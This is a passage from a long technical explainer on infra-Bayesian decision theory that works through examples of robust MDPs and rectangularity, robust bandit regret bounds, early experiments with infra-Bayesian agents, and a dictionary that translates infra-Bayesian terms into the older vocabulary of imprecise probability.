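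Always protecting then has a value of V = 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.94V, or about 4.5. Never protecting has a worst-case value of V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8V, or about 3.6. The robust choice is to protect every year. If the group knew that the probability of extinction without protection was 0.08, doing nothing would be worth about 5.8 and would be better. The length of the project matters too. Working backwards from a fixed final year, the group should stop protecting for the last four years, because too little future value is then at stake to justify the cost. (The post's printed recursion for such problems omits the current year's loss, which has to be added at every step.)

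### Rectangularity

The Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. Researchers often imagine that an opponent called nature chooses the transition probabilities. The equation is correct if nature's choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for another. This condition is called rectangularity because the allowed transition tables then form a Cartesian product of the sets K(s, a), just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

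Here is a two-step problem without it. A fair coin sends the agent to a left or a right room. The machine in the left room pays 1 with probability 1 − p. In the right room, the agent can take a sure 0.3 or play a machine that pays 1 with probability p. The same unknown p, between 0.2 and 0.8, applies to both machines.

| Plan for the right room | Expected value | Worst case | Worst case if each room had its own p |
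|---|---|---|---|
| take 0.3 | 0.5(1 − p) + 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| play | 0.5(1 − p) + 0.5p | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Backward induction starts in the right room, where playing might be worth only 0.2, so it gives taking the 0.3 as the best choice there. But a p that is bad for the agent in one room is good in the other, and the plan to play is worth 0.5 for every p. Backward induction solves the problem in the last column instead.

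Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses a similar shared parameter to show that the best action in a state can depend on where else the agent might have started, so there may be no policy that is optimal for every initial distribution. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof uses a traveller who moves between towns along one-way roads and earns 1 for each visit home. Nature chooses the probability of each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to 1, which links the choices made in different towns. The traveller earns least if forced to tour every town before returning home, and deciding whether a network of roads has such a tour is a well-known NP-hard problem. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that non-rectangular problems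 lack the contracting Bellman operators that make repeated guesses converge.

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately for each state but allows links between the actions available there. The earlier bets for and against rain were linked because they shared one probability of rain, so tossing a coin between them helped. With full rectangularity, nature can in effect see how the coin lands before choosing, so randomising gains nothing. Grand-Clément shows that for compact and convex s-rectangular sets, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to randomise. In one example with two states and two actions, the optimal probability of the first action is √3 − 1. The notes also prove that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that guarantees such results.

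Convexity matters more here than it did for single bets. Suppose one of two buttons always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which. It can press one at random, see what happens and choose correctly from then on. In Grand-Clément's version, with γ = 0.9, this earns about 4.3, while the best policy that ignores the past earns about 2.4. If we make the set of transition tables convex, it includes a table in which each button works half the time, independently on every press. The agent then has nothing to learn, and the guaranteed value falls to about 2.4. Unlike mixing distributions over whole histories, mixing transition tables can change lower expectations.

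Another modelling choice is whether nature may change the probabilities over time. This affects the lower probability that the machine works tomorrow and is broken the day after. It is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if the probability of breaking can change daily, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if that probability is an unknown constant. In a rectangular robust MDP, however, the optimal worst-case value is the same in both cases, a result that Suilen credits to Iyengar in a seminar talk. The values agree because nature can fix, for each state and action, a distribution that minimises E_p(V). V then also solves the ordinary Bellman equation for this fixed table, so even an agent who knew the table could not earn more.

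Recent work studies problems where rectangularity is a poor fit. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) considers a finite set of possible models, one of which applies throughout, and notes that this kind of uncertainty is inherently non-rectangular. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that non-rectangular sets can be narrower and so less conservative, but suggests that to cover them, its regret analysis would need an extra factor for their distance from the nearest rectangular set.

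### Dynamic consistency without offsets

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had published a related condition, also called rectangularity, in 2003. They wanted a maximin agent to be able to condition every distribution and still carry out its plans. Their condition applies to a credal set over whole histories. At every stage, the set must contain every combination of an allowed distribution for the next observation with allowed conditional distributions for what follows. The lower expectation then obeys

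L(f) = L( L(f | next observation) ).

If a plan's continuation is at least as good as another's after every observation, the whole plan is at least as good beforehand. Backward induction and planning in advance therefore agree, and the agent needs no offsets. A rectangular robust MDP meets the condition if nature makes a new choice at every step, but the two rooms with a shared p do not meet it. An agent that conditioned on reaching the right room would find that playing might be worth only 0.2, so it would take the 0.3 and abandon the better plan.

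We can make any credal set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but this may discard knowledge. For example, we know that the probability of drawing red from Ellsberg's urn is 1/3. If we will be told whether the ball is yellow, freely combining the probabilities of yellow (0 to 2/3) with those of red after "not yellow" (1/3 to 1) allows red any initial probability from 1/9 to 1. An agent with this larger set never abandons a plan, but it prefers red to black whether yellow pays 0 or 1, so it no longer has the second of Ellsberg's preferences.

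The infra-Bayesian update keeps the original set and uses offsets. In the right room, each p has mass 0.5 and an offset of 0.5(1 − p), the value that the left room would have provided. Playing is then worth 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p, while taking the 0.3 is worth 0.25 in the worst case, so the agent plays. Epstein and Schneider's condition is the better choice when the steps are unconnected, because it greatly reduces the computation needed for planning. When one unknown quantity affects several steps, enforcing the condition changes the problem the agent is solving.

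### Infra-Bayesian decision processes

*Crisp supra decision processes* defines a supra-MDP as an MDP in which each state s and action a has a credal set T(s, a) of distributions over the next state. The name comes from using losses instead of rewards, which makes the worst case a supremum. Nature follows a "copolicy", which can depend on the whole history but must pick from T(s, a) for the current state and action. A supra-MDP is therefore the same as a rectangular robust MDP. The post proves the corresponding theorem that, with finitely many states and actions and a constant discount factor, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. It also interprets the process as a zero-sum game in which nature moves after seeing the agent's action.

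The post mainly adds a reason for using these models. Suppose a working machine is either new, with a 0.1 probability of breaking, or worn, with a 0.3 probability. An agent that can't track wear can merge the two into one "working" state, whose credal set allows any probability of breaking from 0.1 to 0.3. Any bound on the loss in the merged model also holds in the detailed one. The merged model is more pessimistic than necessary, because it allows a worn machine to become new again, but the agent can plan with it without representing wear.

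In a supra-POMDP, the agent sees observations but not the state. The post proves that any hypothesis generated by a set of environments can be written as a supra-POMDP. Nature picks one environment at the start, and the hidden state stores that environment together with the history so far. After that, every transition has precise probabilities. The two-room example is a supra-POMDP with p as part of the hidden state. It isn't a supra-MDP with only the rooms as states, because p could then change from room to room.

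This generality makes planning harder, since the agent can't solve a Bellman equation over states it doesn't see. Robust POMDPs are the nearest older models, and *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* describes even evaluating a single policy as computationally challenging, because it requires finding nature's best reply. The paper shows that, for some of these problems, one can find an optimal policy for the agent by considering only a subset of nature's policies.

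All these models assume that nature responds to the agent's actions. In the most general infra-Bayesian hypotheses, the credal set over histories can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Aryal and colleagues contrast this with robust MDPs, where the environment typically doesn't depend on the policy. Their test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a box contains a million dollars only if a predictor expects the agent to leave behind a second box holding a thousand. If the agent never randomises and sees the contents only after choosing, an ordinary transition table can represent the problem by treating the contents as a result of the action.

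The stranded hitchhiker from the section on updating is harder to represent, because the rescue comes before the payment. An ordinary environment must give the rescue a probability q that doesn't depend on what the hitchhiker would do later. Paying is then worth 0.4q and refusing 0.5q, so refusing is better for any q above 0 and is the maximin choice over q from 0.01 to 0.99. A policy-dependent hypothesis can set q to 0.99 for a hitchhiker who would pay and 0.01 for one who wouldn't, which makes paying better, as before.

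Kosoy and Appel studied when a policy-dependent hypothesis can be replaced by a set of ordinary environments with little change in expected utilities. This roughly requires that what the agent would do in another situation affect the present only in proportion to the discounted probability of reaching that situation. Their method can require the infinite reward, described earlier, for contradicting a prediction, and the usual robust MDP has no such reward.

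## Learning which credal set is true: robust bandits and regret

Planning with credal sets assumes that the agent already knows them. An agent that doesn't must learn them while acting, and infra-Bayesian theory's main addition to the older literature is its proofs that this is possible. The simplest setting for such proofs is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. On each round, the agent picks one of several "arms" and receives a reward. The choice affects later rounds only through what the agent learns from it.

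### The game and its benchmark

In the best-known kind of bandit problem, each arm has an unknown probability distribution. In a robust bandit, each arm has an unknown credal set. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe this as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner knows a class H of hypotheses, each of which gives every arm x a credal set h(x) over outcomes, and knows the reward r(x, y) for each arm x and outcome y. The adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis h* from H. Each of the T rounds then goes as follows:

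1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y).

The adversary can change the distribution from round to round and can react to everything the learner has done. An arm is worth the lower expectation of its reward, and V* is the highest of these values under h*. The regret is

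R_T = T · V* − the learner's expected total reward.

V* is the reward per round that a maximin agent could guarantee if it knew h* but not what the adversary would do, rather than the reward of the arm that turned out best. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T for every h* in H and every adversary, so in the long run its average reward is at least V*, or arbitrarily close to it.

### A two-arm example

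Suppose that arms A and B each pay 1 or 0, and the learner considers two hypotheses about their chances of paying 1:

| Hypothesis | A | B | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6, from A |
| wide | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4, from B |

With T = 10,000 rounds, one sensible rule is to play A until its average reward after n rounds falls below 0.6 − √(9.21/n), and then play B for good. (The number 9.21 is the natural logarithm of 10,000.)

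If the narrow hypothesis is true, the chance of ever switching is at most 1 in 10,000 by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. A mistaken switch loses at most 0.2 per round, so the expected total loss is at most 0.2.

If only the wide hypothesis is true, the learner has earned at least 0.6n − 3.03√n after n rounds without a switch, while the benchmark is 0.4n. The shortfall is therefore at most 3.03√n − 0.2n, which never exceeds about 11.5. After a switch, B's expected reward is at least 0.4 per round, so the regret stops growing and is at most about 12 over the whole game.

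The learner may never find out which hypothesis is true. If A always pays with probability 0.65, both hypotheses are true, since 0.65 lies in both ranges. The learner stays with A and earns more than either benchmark. The regret bound holds for each true hypothesis, so the learner does nearly as well as the best guarantee that any of them provides.

The same learner can do badly compared with the best arm in hindsight. Suppose the adversary sets A's reward probability to 0.3 until the learner switches to B, after about 100 rounds, and to 0.7 from then on, when B's is 0.4. Always playing A would have collected almost 3,000 more in reward, but the learner's regret against V* is only about 10. V* is lower than the hindsight benchmark, but it is reasonable because the adversary can react to the learner. It could set A's probability to 0.7 only while the learner is playing B, and return it to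 0.3 if the learner went back to A.

Some older algorithms, such as Exp3, compete with the best arm in hindsight. With k arms, Exp3 has regret of about √(kT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The same bound holds for regret against V*, because the arm with the best guarantee would have earned at least V* per round on average. Robust bandits with few arms therefore need no new algorithm. If there are infinitely many arms, the learner can't try them all, so it needs hypotheses that let it infer something about one arm from the results of others.

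### The first bounds

Kosoy introduced the setting in 2024 under the name "imprecise bandits". In the main class of hypotheses, the expected outcome of each arm satisfies linear equations with unknown coefficients. For this class, Kosoy proved that an optimistic algorithm has regret of order √T, or log T when a suitably defined gap separates the best arm from the rest.

The restriction to equations matters because credal sets defined by inequalities can be much harder to learn. Suppose that arms are directions in 100-dimensional space, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and arm x has an expected reward of at least θ·x − 1/2, where θ is a hidden direction. The best arm is θ itself, which guarantees 1/2. An adversary that always gives the lowest reward allowed will give zero unless x is within 60 degrees of θ. Fewer than one direction in ten million is that close, so the learner would find out almost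 nothing about θ until it happened to try one of them. If the expected reward were instead exactly (θ·x + 1)/2, the learner could estimate θ by repeatedly trying 100 linearly independent arms.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, changed the name to "robust" and extended the theory to a much wider range of decision problems. They built on the decision-estimation coefficient of Dylan Foster and colleagues, which measures how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn. The version in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* can be written as

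min over p, max over μ of E[ max f^M − f^M̄(a) ], subject to E[ D²(M̄(a) → M(a)) ] ≤ ε².

Here M̄ is the learner's current estimate of the environment, and f gives the value of each action under a model. The learner chooses a random mixture p of actions a. An opponent then chooses a mixture μ of hypotheses M whose value is higher than what the learner expects to earn, but which are hard to distinguish from M̄ using those actions. If the resulting quantity is small, the learner has a mixture of actions that either earns close to the value of the rival hypotheses or produces evidence against them. Imprecise probability is used in D, which measures the distance from the estimate to a credal set. An estimate inside the set has distance 0, so it provides no evidence against the hypothesis.

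Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret to grow as a power of T with an exponent below 1. The paper also improves the known bounds for robust linear bandits and for robust reinforcement learning with finitely many states, but it doesn't cover how long the computations take. The forum post *linear infra bayesian bandits* had described the 2024 results as a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs too much data. According to the post, an efficient algorithm was missing probably because nobody had got around to finding one.

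### The growing ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak found such an algorithm for a special case. Arms x and outcomes y are points in two balls, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis requires the expected outcome to satisfy

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

where the learner doesn't know the matrices B and C or the vector d. The vectors (1, x, y) that solve the true equations lie in a subspace through the origin. The learner has to find this subspace, or at least the part of it that the adversary uses.

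If the learner could observe expected outcomes directly, each new one would reveal another direction in the subspace. It sees only random outcomes, so it keeps an ellipsoid of vectors that it treats as possible, which starts out very small. It then plays in blocks of n rounds:

1. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, play that arm. Otherwise, score each arm by its lowest reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid, and play the arm with the highest score.
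2. After n rounds with the same arm, average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.

The learner begins by assuming that the adversary has very few options, and adds more only when it sees evidence of them. A minimum over too few options is too high, so the scores are optimistic, apart from a small error due to noise. If a block's average lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner has earned at least the arm's score, which is at most about 1/√n below V*. If the average lies outside, the learner may have lost an amount proportional to n. This can happen only about log n times, because each time the learner stretches the ellipsoid, which increases its volume by at least a fixed factor.

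The total regret is therefore about n log n + T/√n. Setting n to T^(2/3) makes it about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

To reach √T, the learner has to abandon bad blocks early. Let p(x, y) be the squared length of (1, x, y), measured in units of the ellipsoid's radius in that direction. The improved algorithm scores an arm by

min over all outcomes y of r(x, y) + √T · p(x, y),

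so outcomes far outside the ellipsoid still count, but with a penalty. A block ends as soon as its length times the p of its average outcome reaches 1. Strong evidence can end a block after a few rounds, while an arm that performs as expected can continue for thousands. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with this improvement, which it made from their notes. No learner can do better than order √T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have that lower bound.

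In this algorithm, imprecise probability provides the hypotheses, the worst-case scores and the benchmark V*. The computation also relies on duality, as natural extension did, to turn the minimum over outcomes into a maximum. Choosing an arm then becomes a single maximisation, which a known algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The optimism, the bounds on noise and the limit on the number of stretches come from bandit theory. The proof uses no prior, conditioning or offsets, so a reader who understands lower expectations and linear bandits can follow it.

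### Keeping away from tangency

The learner knows the equations only approximately, so a small error in them must not change an arm's value by much. Suppose outcomes are points (u, s) in a disc of radius 1, the reward is s, and the hypothesis requires u = c. The possible expected outcomes form a vertical chord of the disc, and the worst has a reward of −√(1 − c²). If c is 0, an error of 0.01 in c changes this value by about 0.00005. If c is 0.99, the same error can change it from −0.14 to 0, because the line u = 1 touches the disc only at (1, 0).

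Kosoy and Pathak exclude such cases with a condition called transversality. Any point p that solves the equations but lies outside the outcome ball D must satisfy

distance from p to D ≥ S · distance from p to the possible outcomes,

for some fixed S between 0 and 1. For the chord, the largest S that works is √(1 − c²), which is 1 at c = 0 and 0.14 at c = 0.99. Part of the regret bound is proportional to (1 + 1/S)², which rises from 4 to about 65 between these two cases. At the tangent line no positive S works. The learner doesn't need to know S, but the guarantee is weak if S is small.

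### Where efficient learning stops

Small changes to the linear case make the problem NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for three of them:

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball.
- The arms form a polytope, such as a cube.
- The coefficients of y in the equations depend on the arm.

In all three cases, it is hard to find a nearly optimal arm even when the hypothesis is known. With a simplex of outcomes, for example, finding such an arm would solve the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Learning is therefore hard too, because anyone with an efficient learner could find a nearly optimal arm by running the learner against a simulated adversary and looking at which arms it chose.

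The simplex result is the most discouraging for readers of the older theory. The probability distributions on a finite set of outcomes form a simplex, so the NP-hard cases include ordinary credal sets. However, NP-hardness doesn't rule out solving small problems.

Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's constructions, the hidden hypothesis is a group of k nodes in a network, and the best arm is that same group, so planning is trivial once the hypothesis is known. The adversary shows the learner the same network on every round. This is consistent with any group of k nodes that are all linked to one another, and the learner can achieve low regret only by finding such a group, which is NP-hard. The forum post's guess was right for one useful case, but the general problem has no efficient solution unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

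### The first working agents

Kosoy and Pathak proved their bounds without running the learner. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published working infra-Bayesian agents for small problems that use the finite lists of a-measures described earlier. As a check, they gave their agent a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses as a Bayesian agent, and the two agents behaved identically in four bandit problems.

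Their first test of Knightian uncertainty has two arms with the same ranges as the wide hypothesis above. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the arm that guarantees 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some choose the other arm. In the worst case, that arm earns 0.5 less per round than the better arm, while the infra-Bayesian choice earns at most 0.3 less. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have led a Bayesian to the same choice, and that neither agent learns anything here. They also describe their agent's regret as linear in time, because they compare its reward with that of the best arm in the actual environment. The agent has no regret when its reward is compared with V* = 0.4 instead.

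They also tested Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in view and a possible 10 dollars in the closed box. The agent correctly takes only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and both boxes when it is below. The agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so this tests whether it can evaluate policies that influence a prediction, not whether it can learn.

The most informative experiment is a bandit with a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance is 0.01 and that each run lasts 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. This table compares it with Bayesian agents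 that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward:

| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

A badly wrong prior is disastrous for the Bayesian, while the infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster without having to estimate the risk. But the baseline is easy to beat. Once a Bayesian knows which arm is which, the better one has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10q, where q is the probability of a risky world. This is below the other arm's 0.3 whenever q exceeds 0.04, so a Bayesian who thought the two kinds of world equally likely would also have avoided the risky arm. Both agents' hypotheses also include the true world, so the experiment tests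 a bad prior rather than nonrealizability. And since the problems have no states, the experiment doesn't test whether the agent can plan over several steps, which Aryal and colleagues leave for future work.

The agent's caution increases its regret in the safe worlds. A median regret of 39.6 means that it played the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. It had learned which arm was better and avoided that arm because only the better arm can have a trap.

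An agent could instead treat "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses and learn which is true, as a robust bandit learner does. An optimistic learner that had identified the better arm would play it until the first catastrophe. In a risky world, this takes 100 rounds on average, and the expected regret is about 960. In a safe world, the optimistic learner has no regret, while the cautious agent loses 0.4 per round, a total that passes 960 after 2,400 rounds. If the agent could survive a loss of 1,000 and had a long time to recover, learning would be the better choice. If the loss were fatal, a guarantee about long-run regret would not help, and the risk would belong inside the credal set.

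## Translating infra-Bayesian terms into the older vocabulary

Infra-Bayesian writers use their own terms for many objects that statisticians, economists and engineers had already named, and they have changed some of these terms since 2020. A few of the terms also mean something else in the older literature.

### How the two vocabularies arose

Kosoy and Appel worked out the basic theory before they knew of its predecessors. In the 2020 post that defines infradistributions, they mention imprecise probability and Shige Peng's book on nonlinear expectations, and write, "We found out about this after coming up with it independently." A nonlinear expectation assigns values to gambles, but the value of a sum of gambles need not equal the sum of their values. Lower and upper expectations are therefore examples.

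The post claims two innovations: attaching extra data to each distribution so that updates are dynamically consistent, and connecting sets of distributions to environments and reinforcement learning. It presents its first three theorems, about closed convex sets, as fairly elementary results that someone had probably already proved in a more general form.

The claim about reinforcement learning has held up better, because convex lower previsions and Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 update rule already covered much of the other claim.

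Recent papers use some of the older terms again. Gelb's 2025 introduction to credal sets and learnability uses "credal set" for what the 2020 posts called a crisp infradistribution. Kosoy and Pathak credit Levi with the term and Walley with the general theory.

### A working dictionary

The entries marked "same object" assume finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many, the two sides can differ over continuity and countable additivity.

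| Kind of entry | Infra-Bayesian term | Older term | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| same object | crisp infradistribution | credal set, or coherent lower prevision | |
| same object | top infradistribution, ⊤ | vacuous credal set | "top" means the largest set, not the best value |
| same object | crisp infrakernel | a conditional credal set for each value of a variable | must be continuous when there are infinitely many values |
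| same object | pullback of a credal set | natural extension from a coarser set of outcomes | |
| same object | semidirect product | marginal extension | the order of the variables matters |
| same object | free product | all joint distributions with the given marginals | does not assume independence |
| same object | direct product (× in an early post) | marginal extension in which the first variable is irrelevant to the second | depends on the order of the variables, so it is not the independent natural extension |
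| same object | crisp supra-MDP | rectangular robust MDP | uses losses |
| same object | Murphy | nature, or the adversary | not the opponent in the betting argument |
| generalisation | infradistribution | credal set | allows offsets and masses other than 1 |
| generalisation | crisp causal law | robust MDP | the agent may not see the state |
| same word, different meaning | belief function | lower probability computed from masses on events | the infra-Bayesian one takes a policy as its input |
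| same word, different meaning | update | conditioning some or all members of a credal set | the infra-Bayesian one also needs the payoffs outside the event |
| same word, different meaning | sharp | in philosophy, a single precise probability | the infra-Bayesian one is a set of possible outcomes |
| no older counterpart | Nirvana | | a reward for contradicting a prediction |

The pullback's two names look unrelated. Suppose that a function g sends each detailed outcome to a coarser one, and that h is a lower expectation for gambles on the coarse outcomes. The pullback gives a gamble f on the detailed outcomes the value

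sup of h(f′) over all coarse gambles f′ with f′(g(x)) ≤ f(x) for every x.

Suppose outcome *a* has probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing is known about how the rest divides between *b* and *c*. Let the gamble *f* pay 10 on *a*, 0 on *b* and 5 on *c*. The best coarse gamble that never pays more than *f* pays 10 on *a* and 0 on both *b* and *c*, so its lower expectation is 3. Natural extension gives the same answer, because the worst distribution assigns probability 0.3 to *a* and 0.7 to *b*. The free product of a belief about *X* and a belief about *Y* is the intersection of the two sets obtained by pulling each belief back to pairs of values.

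Infra-Bayesian posts use two names for the intersection of sets. One post calls it a supremum, because shrinking a set raises its lower expectations. A later one orders the sets by inclusion and calls it a meet, the lattice-theory term for a greatest lower bound. If one forecaster puts the probability of rain between 0.2 and 0.6 and another puts it between 0.4 and 0.8, both names refer to the interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

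If the two sets have no member in common, their intersection is empty. This is the "bottom" element, ⊥, and it gives every gamble an infinite value because the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. In the older theory, prices that incur a sure loss likewise have an infinite natural extension, which shows that the bettor has made a mistake and needs to revise them. Kosoy and Appel instead use the infinite value to remove impossible cases from the agent's worst case. Nirvana, the infinite reward for contradicting a prediction, is the value of ⊥. If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, ⊥ gives every gamble the value 1, so Nirvana is a reward of 1.

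Murphy is named after Murphy's law, as a footnote in *crisp supra decision processes* explains, and chooses the distribution that is worst for the agent. The opponent in Walley's betting argument chooses stakes and has no influence over the outcome. Murphy's strategy is called a copolicy, a word whose meaning has also changed. An earlier post used it for a deterministic environment, while in a supra-MDP it is a rule that picks an allowed distribution after each history.

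### Words and letters that mislead

In Dempster and Shafer's theory, a belief function takes an event and returns a number between 0 and 1. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020) uses the same term for a function that takes a policy and returns a generalised credal set over histories. The quickest way to tell them apart is to check whether the input is an event or a policy. Both can appear in one problem, since the credal set that an infra-Bayesian belief function assigns to a policy may come from Dempster–Shafer masses.

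"Causal law" is narrower than the older infra-Bayesian term "belief function". Gelb's causal laws all come from sets of environments, while Kosoy and Appel's belief functions also include "acausal" ones, in which the probabilities depend on the policy in ways that no set of ordinary environments can reproduce, as in the stranded hitchhiker's problem. The 2020 definition also accepted incomplete policies, which Kosoy and Appel later dropped because the values for complete policies determine the rest.

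The word "update" causes more serious mistakes. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) lists the generalised Bayes rule, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule as the classical examples, and all three operate directly on credal sets. According to a reply under *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the infra-Bayesian update differs from updating every distribution in the set, and it generally turns a crisp infradistribution into a non-crisp one. Someone who conditions each distribution will therefore get the wrong answer to an infra-Bayesian exercise, even if the exercise starts from an ordinary credal set.

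The letter h also changes meaning between sources. Gilboa and Schmeidler use it for the act that fixes the payoffs outside the event. Kosoy and Appel write g for those payoffs and h for the infradistribution. In Gelb's posts h is a history, and in Kosoy and Pathak's paper it is a hypothesis.

Prices can also seem reversed. *Imprecise Probability I*, a forum note, compares the gap between lower and upper probabilities to a market's bid-ask spread. A customer buys at the upper price and sells at the lower one, but Walley's bettor does the opposite, as a dealer would.

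Some papers are replacing "infra-Bayesian" with "robust". Kosoy's "imprecise bandits" of 2024 became "robust bandits" in 2025, though Aryal and colleagues still used "infra-Bayesian" in their 2026 title. The new word is easy to misread because the learner in a robust bandit has to learn which credal set is true, which a robust Bayesian or the planner in a robust MDP usually doesn't have to do.

Kosoy and Pathak also point out that the "smoothed adversary" in online learning chooses from a credal set, which contains every distribution whose density relative to a fixed base distribution is at most 1/σ. If the base distribution has ten equally likely outcomes and σ = 1/2, no outcome may have a probability above 0.2, so the lower expectation of a gamble is the average of its five lowest payoffs. Unlike in a robust bandit, the learner knows this set from the start, and the learner's regret is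 measured against the best hypothesis in hindsight.

### From rewards to losses

Gelb's posts use losses where the 2020 posts used rewards. If a reward f lies between 0 and 1 and the loss is 1 − f, then

U(1 − f) = 1 − L(f).

When rewards are replaced by losses, lower expectations become upper expectations and maximin becomes minimax. Likewise, "infra" refers to an infimum of rewards and "supra" to a supremum of losses. But usage is uneven. A supra-MDP in *crisp supra decision processes* still has a "transition infrakernel", and Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 paper uses rewards and a minimum. It is safest to check whether a formula is about rewards or losses before copying it.

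Using losses can also remove the need for offsets. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* replaces a-measures with contributions, nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1. A supracontribution is a closed convex set of contributions that includes 0 and, for each of its members, every smaller contribution. Its value for a loss is the largest weighted sum of that loss that any member gives.

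To see where the offset goes, take the earlier infradistribution h(f) = min(f(0), f(1)/2 + 1/2) and write ℓ for the loss 1 − f. Then

h(f) = 1 − max(ℓ(0), ℓ(1)/2).

The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1/2) remain, but the offset of 1/2 is gone. In general, a contribution with total weight λ corresponds to an a-measure with mass λ and offset 1 − λ. Supracontributions therefore describe the infradistributions that Kosoy and Appel call cohomogeneous, as long as at least one member has a total weight of 1.

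The post interprets the missing weight, 1 − λ, as the probability of a logical contradiction, which does the work of Nirvana. One of its examples is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss is 0 for winning $10,000, about 0.99 for getting nothing and 1 for paying $100. Murphy chooses the prediction:

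| Agent's policy | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When the prediction is wrong, the agent's action after heads contradicts it. The half of the probability on heads then vanishes and adds no loss, so the worst case for each policy is the correct prediction, and the agent prefers to pay.

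### A definition translated line by line

Gelb defines a crisp causal law using a set of environments E. In the notation of *crisp supra decision processes*, with "closure" written out where the post has a bar, the definition is

Λ_E : Π → □(A×O)^ω, where Λ_E(π) = closure of ch({μ^π : μ ∈ E}).

The agent then chooses a policy π that minimises

E_Λ(π)[ℓ] = max over θ in Λ(π) of E_θ[ℓ].

The post writes L for the loss, which would clash with the lower expectation here. Each piece has a translation:

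| Notation | In the older vocabulary |
|---|---|
| A and O | the possible actions and observations |
| (A×O)^ω | the outcome space Ω, whose outcomes are infinite histories ("destinies") |
| Π | the available plans, each giving a definite action after every finite history |
| μ^π | the single distribution over Ω that results from following plan π in environment μ |
| {μ^π : μ ∈ E} | the distributions that plan π could produce, with no probabilities over E |
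| ch, with closure | all mixtures of these distributions, and their limits |
| □ | the collection of all credal sets on a space |
| Λ_E | a rule that assigns a credal set to each plan |
| E_Λ(π)[ℓ] | the upper expectation of the loss under plan π |
| minimising over π | Γ-minimax, which is Γ-maximin written with losses |

The definition gives each plan a credal set, which consists of the distributions over histories that the candidate environments allow, together with all mixtures of those distributions. The decision rule is to choose the plan with the smallest upper expected loss.

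Gelb's example has two environments. After action a₀, the observation o₀ has probability 1/12 in one and 1 in the other, so the credal set for a plan that starts with a₀ includes every probability of o₀ from 1/12 to 1. To complete the example, suppose that the agent acts once, that the loss is 0 for o₀ and 1 for the other observation, and that a second action, a₁, has an expected loss of 1/2 in both environments. The upper expected loss is 11/12 for a₀ and 1/2 for a₁, so the agent chooses a₁. If each reward is 1 minus the loss, the lower expected rewards are 1/12 and 1/2, and maximin gives the same choice.

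The agent usually has a prior ζ over several laws and minimises the average of E_Λ(π)[ℓ] over ζ, which is an ordinary expected value of upper expectations. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets* proves that the minimum exists for continuous losses, using the compactness argument given earlier.

The translation leaves out one feature of the older theory. Walley's options are gambles on a shared outcome space, so a single credal set can be used to compare them. A causal law has a separate credal set for each policy and doesn't record which distributions came from the same environment. For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons once, and the chances of a reward are as follows:

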